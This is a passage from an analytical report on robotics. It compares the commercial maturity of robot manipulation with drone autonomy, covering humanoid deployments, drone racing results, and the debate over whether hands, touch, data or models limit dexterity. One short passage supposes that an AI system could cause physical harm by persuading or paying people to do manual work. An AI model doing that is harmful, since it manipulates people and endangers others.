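Sorting packages takes more judgement, because the robot has to find the barcode and turn it the right way. In an hour-long uncut video from Figure, a humanoid did this with about 95% accuracy, moving cardboard boxes quickly and spreading out plastic mailers so that a scanner could read them. Figure's *Scaling Helix* says the system is approaching human-level dexterity and speed, but Epoch AI estimates that the robot in the video was about four times slower than an average worker. Figure also reports a deployment in a logistics environment, but Epoch AI knew of no real-world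 use in February and so graded the task "validated in lab".

Figure's work at BMW is better established. According to Fox, its previous humanoid, Figure 02, handled more than 90,000 components at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and contributed to over 30,000 vehicles, or about three parts per vehicle. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Figure has since put 40 of its newer robots into the same plant.

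Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage bins) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). Totes are about the easiest things for a robot to carry because they all have the same shape. CATL's connector robots do a more delicate job, but they also repeat it at one station.

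Epoch AI gives two views of how valuable more dexterous robots would be to manufacturers. In the first, factories have already divided their work between specialised machines and people who do the thinking, so better robot hands would let them automate few additional jobs. In the second, a cheaper and more general robot would let small firms automate when they can't justify a custom production line. Furniture workshops and small electronics firms would fit the second view, while a car plant probably fits the first.

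### Laboratories

Laboratories can be almost as varied as homes, which makes them hard places for robots to work. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) asks why a robot can't hold a pipette, the tool scientists use to move small amounts of liquid, but it also describes an arm called the Zymate that could pipette, pour and press buttons decades ago. By the 1990s drug companies were screening hundreds of thousands of compounds a day. These machines repeated fixed sequences, and they failed when a cap stuck or somebody left a tube in the wrong place. A scientist deals with such problems constantly, and also has to angle the pipette, touch its tip to the wall of the tube first and stir in a particular way.

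Scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, and manufacturers have automated only a few hundred. One reason is price, since an automated centrifuge costs about $80,000 and an ordinary one about $2,000. Medra AI, a Bay Area start-up, therefore wants general-purpose robot arms to operate ordinary instruments, with scientists correcting the arms as they would a new assistant.

Michelle Lee, Medra's founder, told Nautilus that the company would switch to humanoids within three years. Goldberg called that science fiction, because laboratory work means handling delicate materials and even animals, and nobody understands how to reproduce human dexterity. Lee then estimated that full human dexterity was five to ten years away. Nathan Lepora, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, thinks robots don't need to be humanoid, since legs only carry hands to where the work is and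 an arm hanging from the ceiling would do if it had a good enough hand.

### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

Estimates of how many humanoid robots were deployed in 2025, the last full year, differ by about a factor of two. The bank Barclays estimates that companies deployed 15,000, 90% of them in industrial settings such as manufacturing and warehousing, CBS News reports. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted roughly 7,000 in industrial and professional service use, according to Hart. They may differ on whether a robot on trial counts as deployed.

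Humanoids are rare on either estimate. Manufacturers shipped tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners in the same year, and Amazon alone has over a million robots in its warehouses, most with limited autonomy. Shipments don't reliably show how much useful work a company's robots do. New Market Pitch ranks two Chinese makers, Unitree and AgiBot, first for volume and low cost, but Agility has the most commercial work. When another Chinese company, MindOn, used a Unitree G1, which costs $13,500, to water plants, the robot poured some of the water on the leaves and the floor.

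### The reliability a home needs

Suppose a household robot loads twenty things into a dishwasher, puts away 14 toys and folds 16 towels and shirts every day. That makes 50 manipulations, and the average time between failures is

days between failures = 1 ÷ (50 × failure rate)

| Success rate per manipulation | Average time between failures | Days with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 hours | 0.5% |
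| 99% | 2 days | 61% |
| 99.9% | 20 days | 95% |
| 99.99% | 200 days | 99.5% |

At 99%, something goes wrong every other day. Only the last row meets the standard of Moravec's industrial customers, who would accept one failure in six months.

A lower reliability figure can be misleading if it counts whole chores instead of individual manipulations. Epoch AI thinks a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. If that means 90% of laundry loads, and a load has 16 items, the robot has to fold each item correctly about 99.3% of the time.

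A crooked towel hardly matters, but a dropped glass leaves broken pieces on the floor, and a robot that doesn't notice may drive over them. An owner will probably judge the robot by its worst failures, so its average failure rate is only a rough guide to what the owner will think of it.

### Why a mediocre policy can earn money at a work site

A robot at a work site can be useful despite failing more often than a household robot could, because someone nearby is paid to fix the failures. An arm that moves 500 items an hour with 99% success fails five times an hour. If each failure takes a worker 30 seconds to fix, the arm needs two and a half minutes of attention an hour, so one person could look after about twenty arms. In a home, the only person nearby is the owner, who bought the robot to avoid the work.

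Besides keeping everything in the same place, a manager can give the robot only the part of the job it does well. Dyna's robot, for example, folds towels and napkins but not fitted sheets.

A company that spends months perfecting one motion can spread the cost over 200,000 towels in a quarter, while a household that washes ten towels a week would need almost 400 years to get through as many. Training a household robot is only worthwhile if the same skill works in thousands of other homes, so transfer matters much more in homes.

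Remote help could narrow the gap. Suppose 100 homes each have a robot that attempts 50 manipulations a day and succeeds at 99% of them. Together the robots would fail 50 times a day. If an operator needed ten minutes to fix each failure, the work would take a little over eight hours, or about one person's shift. With one operator for every 100 robots, a home service could make money even if its robots failed too often for owners to accept without remote help. But the robots would have to detect their own failures and call for help, and an operator couldn't fix some failures, such as a broken glass. Tau is far from that ratio, with one person operating each robot.

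## Why drones are ahead of robots with hands

Companies make money from robots with hands mostly where a manager can arrange the building around them and a worker can fix their failures. Drones need much less of this help. In Epoch AI's survey, navigation (getting from place to place without hitting anything) is the most mature task group, and companies already sell it as a service.

### Drones at work

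Wing flies food to DoorDash customers in Charlotte, North Carolina, and Zipline makes deliveries in Dallas and in Pea Ridge, Arkansas. Epoch AI grades food delivery as a pilot because each service covers only a small zone. Practitioners describe the drones as highly reliable, since they fly above most obstacles. Wheeled delivery robots move at about 7 km/h and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Neither kind of robot needs hands, because one person packs the order and another picks it up.

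Other drones inspect places that are dangerous for people. The Elios 3, a $29,000 drone from Flyability, scans the insides of boilers, cooling towers and mine shafts, where there is no GPS signal and little light. It can bump into a wall and keep flying. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, and it had to fly itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.

The evidence on reliability is mostly indirect. Nobody has published failure counts for underwater inspection robots, so Epoch AI infers from years of commercial use that their reliability is well above 99%. Flying drones are also limited by their batteries, which usually last about two hours even in long-range models. Still, these machines work for paying customers in places that nobody rebuilt for them, which few robots with hands can do.

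### Four controls and no contact

A four-rotor drone, or quadcopter, has four things to control. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, a racing drone whose policy outputs the total thrust and the speed of rotation about three axes. The rest follows from equations of motion that engineers know well. In simplified form, they are

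acceleration = (rotor force + air resistance) ÷ mass + gravity

angular acceleration = total torque ÷ moment of inertia

The moment of inertia measures how hard it is to start the drone turning. Engineers can weigh the drone and test its rotors on a bench, so only the air's effects are hard to model, and they matter mainly at high speed.

Two research groups accounted for aerodynamics in different ways. Kaufmann and colleagues flew Swift around its track while external cameras recorded its exact position, then measured the simulator's errors, corrected them and continued training. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) instead randomly varied the drone's physical properties during simulated training, by up to about 50%, so that the policy couldn't rely on exact values. The drone's times on the real course closely matched the simulated average, but the simulator was worse at predicting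 crashes because it left out some of the vision system's errors.

A drone can fly well despite being trained in an inaccurate simulation because it can keep correcting its errors. If the real air resistance is 30% higher than the simulated value, the drone drifts slightly off its path and the policy steers it back. In MonoRace, the policy runs 500 times a second.

A 30% error in friction can make a robot's grip slip. Suppose two fingers each squeeze a plug with 10 newtons, and the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.5. In the simulator, the fingers can push with 2 × 0.5 × 10 = 10 newtons before the plug slips. If the real coefficient is 0.35, they can push with only 7 newtons. A push of 8 newtons then works in the simulator, but on the real robot the plug slides back between the fingers.

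Each contact can stick, slide or break, and the object moves differently in each case. With two fingers on the plug and two prongs against the wall plate, there are up to 3⁴ = 81 combinations, although physics rules out many. The robot often can't detect which one applies.

Drones also have much more room for error. A racing gate is 1.5 m wide, so a drone 30 cm across has 60 cm to spare on each side. In the USB tests described earlier, the robot always succeeded if it started within 3 mm of the right position. If an arm with a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre aims 1 mm too deep into a wall, it pushes with 50 newtons, more than the tighter household outlet needed.

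| | Racing drone | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to control | 4 | 7 for an arm with a gripper, 28 with a 22-joint hand |
| Contact | None in normal flight | Several at once, with unknown friction and stiffness |
| Room for error | Tens of centimetres | Often about a millimetre |
| Simulation | Predicts lap times well, crashes less well | Unreliable for tasks that depend on contact |
| After a mistake | Usually a crash | Often a second try, if the robot notices |

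Robots with hands have the advantage in the last row. A racing drone that clips a gate is usually out of the race, but a robot that misses the slots with a plug can usually try again, which is why retrying raises its odds of plugging in a lamp so much.

### Races against human pilots

In drone racing, a pilot steers a drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. In the first competition for autonomous drones, in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second, slower than a person walks. Fortune (2019) reported that the best autonomous drone of that year, from Delft University of Technology, needed 11 seconds for a course that the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher flew in six.

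Swift, built by researchers in Zurich and at Intel, was the first autonomous drone to compete with human champions. In 2022, it raced three of them over three laps of a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise and flew drones of the same weight, shape and power. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper.

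Swift won 15 of its 25 races against the champions. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 41% to 77%, so the races show that Swift was about as good as the champions but not that it was better. It flew the fastest race, by half a second. It lost two races because it was slower and eight because it hit a gate or the opponent's drone.

Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and it could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot can't. But its camera took 30 pictures a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120. Its vision system could also fail if the lighting changed, and it needed the external cameras for training. *On Your Own* (2025) shows that such equipment matters. Its drone outperformed professional pilots in a hall with measuring equipment, but was only competitive with a champion in a hall without it.

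The Delft laboratory's drone won on a course that outsiders had built. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League set up 11 gates in a hall 100 by 30 metres. It supplied the drones, allowed only one camera and a motion sensor, and banned outside positioning systems and precise measurement of the track. The Delft system, MonoRace, flew two laps in 16.56 seconds and reached 100 km/h. It then beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes this as the first AI win over a human pilot in an international racing competition.

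The heat results are less one-sided than the headline. None of the three pilots recorded a time against MonoRace, but MonoRace didn't record one in the final either. Still, the organisers timed it at 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, and the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds.

MonoRace's safer policies flew more slowly. The most reliable one took about 23 seconds, slower than several of the human runs, and completed 88.4% of its 43 flights. Most of the failures came from hardware or from work in progress, but a delivery company couldn't accept that failure rate.

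Bahnam and colleagues describe a flight plan for MonoRace that contained a map of the gates, which the drone compared with what its camera saw. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* is therefore misleading when it reports that MonoRace flew without a preloaded map. Bahnam's team also trained and tuned its policies for that course. By the five levels of evidence, this is a very impressive level 2 result (repeated success in a fixed set-up).

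In January 2026, the same league held a second championship, again with one camera and a motion sensor per drone (DroneDJ, 2026), and a human pilot won. tbreak's *Man vs Machine* reports that a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute flew the fastest autonomous lap, in 12.032 seconds. But the institute's team lost the best-of-nine final 5–4 to the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim, according to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026). Kim often let the AI drone lead and flew cleanly until it crashed. In the last heat, the AI drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover.

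Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that unfamiliar lighting can interfere with the camera and that air from a nearby drone can disturb the sensors. In a separate race with four autonomous drones, only one finished. Two hit gates almost at once, and a third spiralled off course.

The AI Grand Prix, a newer competition, tests whether drones can race on a course they don't know. According to its website, all teams use identical drones with one camera, and the software may get only rough gate positions. The defence company Anduril founded the contest, and about 3,000 teams entered the 2026 season. *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, a Czech article by Brejlová, describes the semi-final in California, where 15 teams had four drones each and broke them quite often. One team's drone took off at full speed and crashed into the first gate.

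The Czech team Remānguys came ninth and reached the final. Its drone flew slowly, finding one gate and passing carefully through it before looking for the next. Faster teams may have done much better, but all the champion-level times come from courses the teams had prepared for. Drones also have trouble applying what they learned on one course to another, although they can still get round an unfamiliar course slowly.

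### What drones do by themselves in war

Software usually keeps a small military drone level and steady, and many drones can hold their height or follow a planned route while they have a position signal. Some can keep following an object that a pilot has marked, which helps if the radio link fails. A person generally still plans the mission, steers the drone through its camera, identifies targets and decides whether to attack.

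The radio link between drone and pilot is a weakness. Brejlová reports that front-line pilots have to stay within range of their drones and that there aren't enough pilots. Remānguys hopes to remove the pilot altogether. *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, 2026) calls the 2025 race an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" for war, a reference to the program that beat a Go champion in 2016.

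Racing is a fair test of the flying skill a military drone needs, because a drone must steer fast with one camera and no satellite signal when an enemy jams its radio. But the race drones looked for large gates of a known shape whose approximate positions were already mapped. Winning races is almost no evidence about whether a drone can tell a soldier from a civilian.

### Humanoids that run and dance

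Humanoid robots are also better at moving around than at handling objects. Six Degrees of Robotics' *Manipulation Is the New Frontier* describes walking, balance and jumping as largely solved, but not handling unfamiliar objects or recovering from a slipping grip. In Artificial Analysis' simulated tests, the language models could reliably make a humanoid walk but hardly ever got a dish into the rack.

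Contact alone doesn't explain why robots fail at manual tasks, because a robot can run even though it hits the floor with every step and has no exact measurement of how slippery the floor is. But the floor is usually flat and hard, only two feet touch it, and a foot that lands 2 cm from its target normally still supports the robot. A dancing robot can copy a recorded routine while it keeps its balance, and moving furniture outside the dance floor doesn't change the routine. In both cases the robot mainly has to control its own body, which its makers can measure and simulate. To plug in a lamp, it has to control another object through contacts that are small, hidden and different in every home.

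Contact therefore seems to be hardest when it also requires precision or when the objects vary. In a May 2026 demonstration that fits this pattern, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, wrapped its arms around a 23 kg mini-fridge, carried it to a table and turned its torso through 180 degrees to put it down. Atlas learned this by trial and error in simulation, and the company moved the policy to the real robot within weeks. The task requires contact and a lot of balance, but the fridge can sit a centimetre or two out of place without harm. One video is level 1 evidence, but it suggests that simulation can teach some kinds of manipulation well before it can teach a robot to fit a wrench to a nut.

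### Drones with arms

A drone with an arm has to fly and handle objects at once. Researchers have built such drones for more than a decade. These machines are a good test of whether flying well makes handling objects easier.

Ordinary quadcopters are probably poorly suited to tasks that require pushing or pulling. An arm bolted to a bench can push hard because the bench takes the reaction force, but a quadcopter can push sideways only by tilting. Gravity pulls a 2 kg quadcopter down with about 20 newtons, so it must lean at about 45 degrees to push or pull on a plug with 20 newtons.

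When the plug suddenly comes out of the wall, the drone accelerates backwards at about 10 metres per second squared. If it takes 0.2 seconds to level out and the acceleration falls steadily to zero, it moves

10 × 0.2² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.13 m

and is still travelling at one metre per second. A racing policy could easily catch the drone in open air, but 13 cm is a long way in the gap behind a sofa.

Some designers tilt the rotors so that the drone can push without leaning. That makes flying easier, but the arm still has to line up the prongs, sense the friction and detect when the plug is fully in. Inspection firms' contact drones mostly press a sensor against a wall, which requires steady force but no fine alignment. A drone that could enter an unfamiliar home and plug in a lamp would be evidence of skill in both flying and manipulation, and almost all the doubt would be about the manipulation.

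### Simple hardware and large markets

A sceptic could say that drones lead for the more ordinary reason that they are cheap, simple and sold in huge numbers, so more people have worked on making them fly themselves. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made 16 million drones in 2025, compared with 570,000 robotic arms and 16,000 humanoids. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Racing-style drones are simple enough that small workshops in Ukraine began building them without proper factories, and worldwide production of them has passed two million a year. Governments also buy drones in bulk. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of one competition, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

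This explains much of why drones are so common. It explains much less of why they fly so well by themselves, for several reasons.

Humanoids are the clearest evidence that robots can move well without simple hardware or large sales. Atlas has 56 joints, and the market for humanoids is tiny, with most buyers wanting them for research or publicity. Even so, humanoids are better at running than at loading dishwashers.

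Robotic arms have also had a large market for a long time. Manufacturers were already making close to the hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s, yet most arms still repeat scripted motions. Factories wanted scripted arms, so a lack of money for autonomy could explain why arms lagged in the past. It doesn't explain recent years, when investors have put billions of dollars into robots that handle objects.

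The best racing drones took much less effort to develop than robots with hands. MonoRace's control policy has three layers of 64 artificial neurons, or roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the language model inside π0.7 has four billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since MonoRace uses a separate network to find the gates and doesn't have to understand instructions. But a policy that small couldn't steer a drone at 100 km/h if flying were as messy a control problem as handling a cord.

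Troha (2026), in *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*, reports that a team of Georgia Tech students and one former student came seventh of about 3,000 teams in the AI Grand Prix's virtual rounds. The team formed in June, worked mostly at weekends and used traditional equation-based control methods without reinforcement learning. The virtual rounds leave out real air and real cameras, so this result shows only that the basic control problem is manageable. Even in simulation, though, Hansen and colleagues' robot hands failed nearly half of their insertions.

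Hardware still matters for robot hands. Expert teleoperators using the same heavy arms as π0.7 folded T-shirts no more reliably than it did, so better software alone might not have helped much. By contrast, a person using a similar gripper could complete ContactBench's charger task, which the policies usually failed, though that person could also feel the plug through the handle.

Drones therefore seem to lead in autonomy mostly because their control problem is easier. Cheap hardware and large markets then helped companies turn that lead into products.

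### Two abilities under one name

"Physical AI" covers at least two abilities, moving through the world and changing things in it by touch, and progress in one is weak evidence about the other. A drone beating a world champion, for example, is little reason to expect a robot to plug in a lamp much sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early, which fits robots with hands much better than drones. The two abilities still overlap, since both benefit from better vision and training in simulation, and the Atlas fridge video shows that methods can cross over.

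It could be more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and conclude, after watching a robot drop a plug, that AI can't yet do much harm in the physical world. Armed drones and cameras that follow people don't need fingers. An AI system could also cause physical harm by persuading or paying people to do the manual work.

Even so, drones depend on human hands to charge their batteries, attach their loads and replace broken parts. Remānguys finished its semi-final with two of its four drones working and a box of spares. A fleet of autonomous drones could be very dangerous even if its owners needed human mechanics to keep it flying for a month.

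## What holds manipulation back: hands, touch, data or models

Roboticists mostly agree that handling objects is harder for robots than flying, but they disagree about what is holding manipulation back. Rodney Brooks blames poor hands and a lack of touch, and Ken Goldberg blames a shortage of training data. Ajeya Cotra suspects that the robots' software is the main limit, while Timothy B. Lee also stresses the cost of keeping the machines running. Forecasters need to know who is right because hardware and software improve at different speeds. A company can send a better model to all its robots overnight, but it takes years to design a better hand, manufacture it and find out how long it lasts.

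### Hands and touch

Brooks, who has worked on robots since the 1970s and co-founded the company behind the Roomba, argued for the importance of touch in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force. Brooks describes two videos from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed with anaesthetic, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

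Robot hands have nothing comparable. The parallel gripper that most robots use dates from the 1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial work.

The more controversial argument is about training. Figure and Tesla hope that robots will learn to use their hands from video of people, much as neural networks learned to recognise speech, label images and write. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form based on human senses or language. For example, speech recognisers usually receive sound split into frequency bands, and engineers based part of the design of image recognisers on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Engineers have no comparable tradition for touch, because nobody has developed a good way to record, store and replay it.

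Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing, a direct link from what the robot senses now to its next movement. People seem instead to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The argument from history is suggestive but not conclusive. Careful preparation came before past successes, but that doesn't show that learning would have failed without it, and many newer image models work without the design that Brooks cites.

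The results since then are mixed. Brooks cited Holson's 15 chores as examples of what a humanoid would have to do, and within months robots had done 11 of them. Physical Intelligence's robot used a key by vision alone, but its policies failed about half the time. They also learned from teleoperation, so they don't test the claim about video. Figure's 30-home trial is a better test, and recordings of people helped a great deal there, but tidying toys and folding towels rarely require accuracy to within a centimetre.

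Brooks predicted in January 2026 that the dexterity of robots in actual use might improve markedly but would still be "pathetic" next to human hands after 2036. He has a commercial interest here, because he co-founded Robust.AI, which sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked why it doesn't build humanoids.

### The data gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, and asks how long it will take. The calculation converts the text and images used to train a large model into the time a person would need to read or view them, which comes to about 100,000 years. As a rough check, someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would get through

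100,000 × 525,600 minutes × 240 words ≈ 13 trillion words

in that time, which is about the size of the text collections behind recent language models.

Robots need video paired with records of their own movements. In August 2025, the largest such dataset from teleoperation held about one year of recordings, which teams had collected in just under a year. At that rate, collecting a dataset the size of a language model's would take about 100,000 years. Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work gives only eight more hours of data.

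Goldberg doesn't think online video or simulation will close the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Simulation works well for flying and backflips, but when a robot handles objects, an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass of water.

Goldberg instead suggests using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough at one job to sell, then collecting data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years as its robots sorted more than 100 million packages.

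Companies that record people at work have since built larger datasets. Generalist had 270,000 hours in November 2025, or about 31 years, and 500,000 hours in April 2026, or about 57 years. At that pace, the company would still need roughly 1,600 years to reach 100,000 years of data. But the pace depends on how much a company is willing to spend. A dataset of 100,000 years is 876 million hours, or one working year for about 440,000 people. If recording cost $20 an hour, the dataset would cost about $17.5 billion, a huge sum but one that AI companies already spend on data centres.

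Goldberg could reasonably object that these recordings come from people holding grippers, so they don't include a robot's movements, and that half a million hours of similar work may teach less than the enormous variety of text on the internet. But the target of 100,000 years is only an analogy with language models, and nobody knows how much data a robot needs. Many policies also start from a model that has already learned from text and images. Generalist's models became useful with less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure, which suggests that many tasks need much less data.

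In *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025) take an optimistic view, arguing that modern AI turns most obstacles in robotics into data problems, which companies know how to solve. Even so, they place tasks that depend on force, such as starting a screw on the right thread, in their highest level of autonomy and describe them as still in research.

### Models

In the debate with Lee, Cotra leans towards the view that humanoids are of little use because they have bad brains rather than bad bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoids, so if better software could put them to work, the number of useful robots could rise very quickly.

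Cotra reasons from what happened with thinking tasks. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods, and then models trained on a wide range of text learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern, with general-purpose robots taking over the tasks that specialised machines can't do. Self-driving cars are another precedent, because Cotra thinks software was their main limit too.

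Cotra holds this view loosely and says hands or touch may turn out to be inadequate. If so, the reason would matter. If engineers could build a great hand for $100 million but nobody had found it profitable, the problem would be money, and it would probably shrink as production grew. If nobody knew how to build one at any price, Brooks would have the better explanation.

The best evidence that models hold manipulation back comes from cases where the model changes and the robot doesn't. Success on XDOF's real-robot test doubled in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and no robot hand improved that much in the same time.

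### Wear, batteries and repair

Lee agrees with Brooks about hands and adds that cost, battery life and durability would be problems even if robots had good ones. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. A business can't rely on a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out.

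Lee's example is Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well when Lee visited the company. Six years later it had grown a lot, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Lee suspects the reasons are a mix of engineering for reliability, maintenance costs and thin profits.

The evidence on wear differs by kind of robot. Brooks reports that a Sawyer, a one-armed robot from his former company Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours when its factory in Oregon shut it down. That is more than 17 years of ordinary working weeks. Lee's concern therefore applies much more to walking robots and many-fingered hands than to fixed arms. Brooks says that current humanoids run for only minutes on a battery and can't recharge themselves.

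Reliability also means completing the task without help, and even large amounts of data don't guarantee that. Goldberg says Ambi's machines still drop a package a few times an hour. They have handled 100 million packages over 22 robot-years, or about 520 an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of roughly 99.4%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how long each failure takes to fix. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that early picking robots often needed a person to pause the line, which took about six minutes on average. If an arm attempts 500 picks an hour and every failure causes such a stop, the stops would take up half of every hour at 99% success and about 18 seconds at 99.99%. Some companies reached 99% after having arms practise picking for months, but found getting from there to 99.99% almost as hard, partly because each new product set them back.

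### What a person can do with the same robot

Teleoperation helps show whether a robot's hardware or its control policy is the limit. If a person steering a robot can do a task, the arm, hand and cameras are good enough for it, so a policy that fails at the same task on the same robot must lack something else.

The most useful comparison is in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). People did ten everyday tasks, either with their bare hands or by steering two robot arms, making 40 attempts at each task with each method. The tasks included folding a towel, taking the cap off a marker pen, pouring water and scooping salt with a spoon. The robot had a two-fingered gripper for four tasks and a five-fingered hand for the other six.

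| Method | Successes in 400 attempts | Time compared with bare hands |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 397 | 1× |
| Virtual-reality controls | 309 | 10.7× |
| Moving a matching pair of arms | 328 | 8.0× |
| Matching arms that pass back forces | 360 | 7.2× |
| Matching arms with learned guidance | 394 | 6.2× |

The time column is the sum of the average times for the ten tasks, counting only successful attempts. In the last row, software trained on earlier successes and failures makes the controls harder to move when the operator is heading for a mistake.

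The hardware was evidently good enough for these tasks, since success rose from 77% to 98.5% with the same robot arms and hands. Operators uncapped the marker in at least 32 of 40 attempts with every method, while GPT-6 Astra, on a different robot, failed all three of its attempts. This strongly supports Cotra's view on tasks of this kind. But the robots took six to eleven times as long as bare hands, so the test doesn't show that the hardware can work at a useful speed. Some of the delay comes from the controls, since π0.5's few successful charger insertions took slightly less time than a person's.

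Success rates were similarly high in *FingerViP* (2026), where operators averaged 96.5% across four tasks, including pressing a button inside a narrow box and finding an object behind a curtain. The failures came from unstable hand tracking and network problems. Volunteers in *TeleDex* (2026) opened an egg carton with a robot hand after two minutes of practice.

For plugs and keys, success depends heavily on what the operator can feel. In *HapCompass* (2026), operators inserted USB plugs 98.3% of the time with a device that conveyed the direction of the force on the robot's fingers. The device also raised their success with a key from 63.2% to 100%. A controller-based method worked as well for USB plugs but succeeded only 42.5% of the time with the key, apparently because operators couldn't tell which way to move after hitting an obstacle. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), touch feedback raised nine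 volunteers' success rates on all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points.

These results support both Cotra and Brooks. The hardware can insert a key every time, as Cotra would expect, but only when the person controlling it receives useful touch information. That person also has a lifetime of experience of how keys and plugs feel, which a policy trained on video doesn't have.

A failed teleoperation test is much weaker evidence about the hardware than a successful one. In *Mana*, operators succeeded only about 30% of the time with tongs because they couldn't precisely control the force on such thin tools, while a policy trained in simulation succeeded about 70% of the time across the tools. Testing the hand only by teleoperation would have led people to wrongly blame the hardware. The method of control may also matter. Novices in *DexTeleop-0* (2026) picked up a peg every time, but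 inserted it in only 13 of 25 attempts with the new method and 16 of 25 with an older one, a difference that could easily be luck.

The evidence is weaker for tools. In Yang and colleagues' trials with the T-handle wrench, a third of the attempts failed even with a person steering the hand, but the trials don't show whether the hand or the controls caused the failures.

### Robot fingertips and human fingertips

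Communications of the ACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* compares measurements of robot and human hands:

| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial detail at the fingertip | Tells two points apart at 2.8–3.5 mm | Reconstructs shape to 0.03–0.1 mm |
| Force | Notices a change of about 0.16 newtons at 1 newton | Typical error of about 0.026 newtons, between 0.03 and 0.8 newtons |
| Pinch strength | About 70–100 newtons | A few dozen newtons per fingertip in research hands |
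| Small parts | Places 7 mm pegs in seconds | Many tests still use parts centimetres across |

The first two rows overstate how much better robot fingertips are than human ones, so they are a weaker objection to Brooks's argument than they appear. Telling two still points apart is a crude measure of touch, and one of the Johansson papers that Brooks lists found that human touch receptors respond to details as small as a single fingerprint ridge. The force figures also aren't directly comparable, because the human figure is the smallest change a person can notice and the sensor figure is its measurement error.

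A more important difference is that sensors with this resolution cover a small patch of one finger, and nobody has yet made a durable sensing skin for a whole hand. Xiang and colleagues' fingertip sensors were so bulky that the researchers had to remove them for two of the six tasks, picking up a thin card and taking a single utensil out of a full bin. For the other four, they covered the soft sensing pads with a protective layer to slow wear, the kind of problem Lee has in mind.

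Strength limits many-fingered hands more than simple grippers. The two-fingered gripper that Zhou, Li and colleagues used can squeeze with up to 140 newtons. Pushing a plug into the tightest outlet that Xiang and colleagues measured takes 37 newtons per finger, and holding the wrench handle in the earlier example takes 50. A research hand with a few dozen newtons per fingertip could be too weak for both tasks. Engineers therefore have to choose between a strong gripper that can't shift a tool within its grasp and a nimble hand that may not hold the tool firmly enough.

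### What the touch results show

ContactBench's finding that touch sensors didn't help can be read as evidence for or against Brooks.

However, two of the policies received touch data and still didn't learn to search for the slots, so better fingertips alone wouldn't have fixed the problem. The robots lacked either a policy that could use the touch data or enough recordings to train one.

The case for touch rests on the person who recorded the demonstrations, who had no better view than the robot. Xiang and colleagues point out that the charger hid its prongs from the wrist camera, so this person had to find the slots by feel, which shows how much useful information touch provides. Brooks complains that no large store of touch data exists, and 100 recordings of a few seconds each can't make up for that.

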